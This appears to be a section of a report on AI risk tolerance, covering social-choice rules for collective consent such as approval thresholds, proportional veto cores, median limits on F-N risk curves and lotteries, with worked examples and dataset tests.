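In practice, AI developers set the tolerance for risk implicitly by choosing which safeguards to build, and outsiders mostly can't tell what level of risk they have accepted. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) says that regulators should in principle set this tolerance for society through democratically legitimate processes, eventually as a product of probability and severity. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the lack of an accepted tolerance lets developers use the language of safety engineering for claims nobody can verify. Two problems described in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* would remain even if a tolerance were published. Companies often leave out the safety margins that regulatory documents require, and few researchers have studied how to combine separate AI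 risks into a judgement on the whole system.

In October 2024, Dalrymple's programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams to work on questions like these for up to 18 months. In its call, the programme asked which processes could best elicit "societal risk curves" to guide safety evaluations and deployment decisions. In a footnote, it identified these as F-N curves and expressed interest in adapting them for high-stakes AI. The programme also sought bargaining methods for stakeholders whose risk tolerances can't be reconciled. Such methods would supply the bargaining step in Dalrymple's earlier Open Agency Architecture.

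ARIA funded six teams, whose projects range from AI that follows the law to ways of verifying AI safety without revealing private information. Risk curves do not appear in any of the project titles. The closest to the question are Aviv Ovadya's project on deliberation about AI specifications and Markus Brill's on aggregating safety preferences. In the revised programme thesis, Ammann adds that methods for combining preferences should work even when people's attitudes to risk are only partly known.

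#### Three reasons to withhold consent

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brill's project, presents a general theory of how a society might decide what to permit. Each voter rates a set of options and states which are acceptable. A rule then selects the options that have collective consent, which may be all of them or none. The options could be AI plans or whole risk curves, although the paper doesn't test either.

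Dong and colleagues give three reasons for withholding consent from an option. Too few people may accept it, it may impose a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a decisively better option may be available.

An approval threshold rejects options with too little support by passing only those that at least a fixed share of voters, such as half, accept. Dong and colleagues prove that this is the only kind of rule that judges each option independently of the others, treats identical options alike, ignores who the voters are and never penalizes an option for gaining an approval. They don't specify the share, and suggest that some settings may need 90% and others only 40%. Someone therefore still has to choose the share before voters can use the rule to set limits.

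A threshold can't tell whether the people who reject an option have anything in common. If 35 residents out of 100 live beside a proposed plant and all consider it one of the worst options, a majority can still approve it. The "disapproval veto core" protects such groups by giving each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group S can block an option c if every member finds c unacceptable and

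share of options that all of S prefer to c > 1 − |S|/n

where |S| is the size of the group and n is the number of voters. With ten options, the 35 residents can block the plant if they all reject it and agree that at least seven options are better. The rule can therefore always name a group responsible for an exclusion, which helps with accountability.

But the veto core can admit an option that almost nobody accepts if the people who reject it disagree about what would be better. Dong and colleagues correct this by dividing |S| by the number of people who accept the option instead of by n. If the other 65 residents accept the plant, the 35 need to agree on only five better options. If fewer than half of all voters accept an option, the people who reject it can always block it together. Doubling everyone's veto power would also correct the problem, but it would let small groups block twice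 as much. A group of ten in 100 can be sure of blocking about 11% of the options under Dong and colleagues' rule, compared with 10% under the original rule and 20% with doubled vetoes.

The paper identifies decisively better options through pairwise majority comparisons that favour accepted options over rejected ones. If there is at least one option that everybody accepts, only unanimously accepted options remain. This makes sense when people are choosing among similar medical treatments, but it would be a strict rule for approving AI plans. If doing nothing is an option and everybody accepts it, one person's disapproval is enough to exclude any other plan, however large its benefits.

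#### The tests on five datasets

Dong and colleagues applied the rules to 319 sets of AI answers to ethical questions, 600 artificial elections, nine surveys about political elections, 60 cases based on a survey about kidney allocation, and 60 based on the Moral Machine, an experiment on dilemmas for self-driving cars. The original veto core admitted options without majority support in 52 of the 319 sets of AI answers and in every political, kidney and Moral Machine case. In the typical political case, only 4% of voters approved of the least popular option it admitted.

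A majority threshold had the opposite weakness. In 50 of the 319 sets of AI answers and 37 of the 60 kidney cases, it admitted an option that a minority could have blocked with less than its proportional veto. The approval-weighted veto core had neither problem in any dataset, but it often admitted options that some people rejected even when other options had unanimous approval. Only adding the pairwise comparisons prevented this.

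These results are good evidence that the three reasons conflict in realistic cases. They don't show that the reasons are the right ones, because the tests count departures from the same principles the rules were designed to satisfy. Some of the approvals are also constructed, as in the kidney cases, where a voter counts as accepting a recipient if a formula based on the voter's priorities gives a positive score. Nobody in these datasets was asked to accept or reject a probability of harm, which people may find much harder.

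### Setting a curve by medians

A more direct way to choose a numerical limit is to ask everyone for a number and take the median. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, suggest this for the thresholds that an AI system must meet before deployment, because medians limit the influence of outliers and strategic voting. If three people propose limits of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, the median is 0.1. If the most lenient person exaggerates and asks for 1, the median stays at 0.1, but the average rises from about 0.10 to 0.37. Bachmann and colleagues also say they know of no work on choosing metrics and thresholds together.

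A risk curve raises a closely related difficulty because it consists of many thresholds. In this report's own example, three stakeholders, Priya, Tom and Ruth, each state the yearly frequency they would allow for accidents with at least one death, F(1), and for accidents with at least 10,000 deaths, F(10,000).

| | Limit on F(1) | Limit on F(10,000) | Plans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 0.1 | 0.000001 | A, C |
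| Tom | 0.01 | 0.0001 | A, D |
| Ruth | 0.2 | 0.00001 | A, C, D, E |
| Medians | 0.1 | 0.00001 | A, C, D, E |

Plan E has F(1) = 0.1 and F(10,000) = 0.00001, so it just meets both median limits, but only Ruth accepts it. Priya rejects it because its disasters are ten times as frequent as she allows, and Tom because its small accidents are ten times as frequent as he allows.

E meets the median limits because objections are counted separately at each level. Priya and Ruth accept its small accidents, and Tom and Ruth accept its disasters, so a majority accepts E at each level. But Ruth is the only person in both majorities. Voting theorists call this pattern a discursive dilemma.

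With an odd number of stakeholders, the median limits can only be wrong by being too lenient. If most people accept a plan as a whole, most accept it at each level, so it also meets every median limit. But a plan can meet every median limit and still be rejected by most people, and adding levels can increase the number who reject it. Suppose the three stakeholders also limit accidents with at least 100 deaths, which plan E causes with a frequency of 0.001. If Priya and Tom would allow 0.002 and Ruth only 0.0001, E still meets every median limit, but now all three reject it.

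A regulator can prevent this by requiring more than a simple majority at each level. If three-quarters of people accept the limit at each of two levels, at least half accept both, because at most a quarter object to each. With five levels, 90% must accept each limit to guarantee that at least half accept them all. This is the union bound again, applied to objectors instead of accidents. The higher threshold gives small groups much influence over each limit, and it approaches unanimity as levels are added.

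#### Voting on whole plans or whole curves

If the three vote on whole plans, E loses two to one, B loses unanimously, and A, C and D pass. They wouldn't need to meet for every plan, because a verifier could store each person's curve, check a plan's certified frequencies against all three, and admit the plan if it satisfies at least two. This is an approval threshold of one half in Dong and colleagues' sense, with each vote determined by a stored curve.

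Under majority voting on plans, two plans can also pass separately but fail together. The three would approve C and D separately, but running both would produce almost the same frequencies as E at both levels, so Priya and Tom would reject the pair. The regulator would therefore have to check each new plan together with those already running, and the order in which developers applied could decide which plans were approved.

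Voting on whole curves could still admit E. Suppose each person prefers the curve closest to their own, measured by how many factors of ten separate the two curves' limits at each level. Priya would rather have Ruth's curve than Tom's, and Tom would rather have Ruth's than Priya's. Ruth's curve therefore beats each of the others by two votes to one, and it admits E. Ruth fully endorses this result, whereas a curve made from medians might not have anyone's full endorsement. But Ruth's curve still allows E, which most of the group rejects.

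A group can also compromise by choosing among its options at random. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies groups in which each stakeholder has a minimum standard and answers only yes or no to a proposed lottery over the options. In one example, every option is unacceptable to at least one of three people, but all three accept a lottery that chooses the options with probabilities of 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15. The paper's algorithms find such a lottery or prove that none exists, in which case the group needs better options.

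A lottery would also satisfy Priya, Tom and Ruth. If an AI carries out plan E with a probability of one in ten and otherwise does nothing, F(1) falls to 0.01 and F(10,000) to 0.000001, which meets everyone's limits. Choo and colleagues assume that people judge a lottery by its average, which is also how these limits are applied. If Priya and Tom instead want their limits to hold after the draw, they should refuse the lottery, because one time in ten the AI would carry out the plan they had both rejected.
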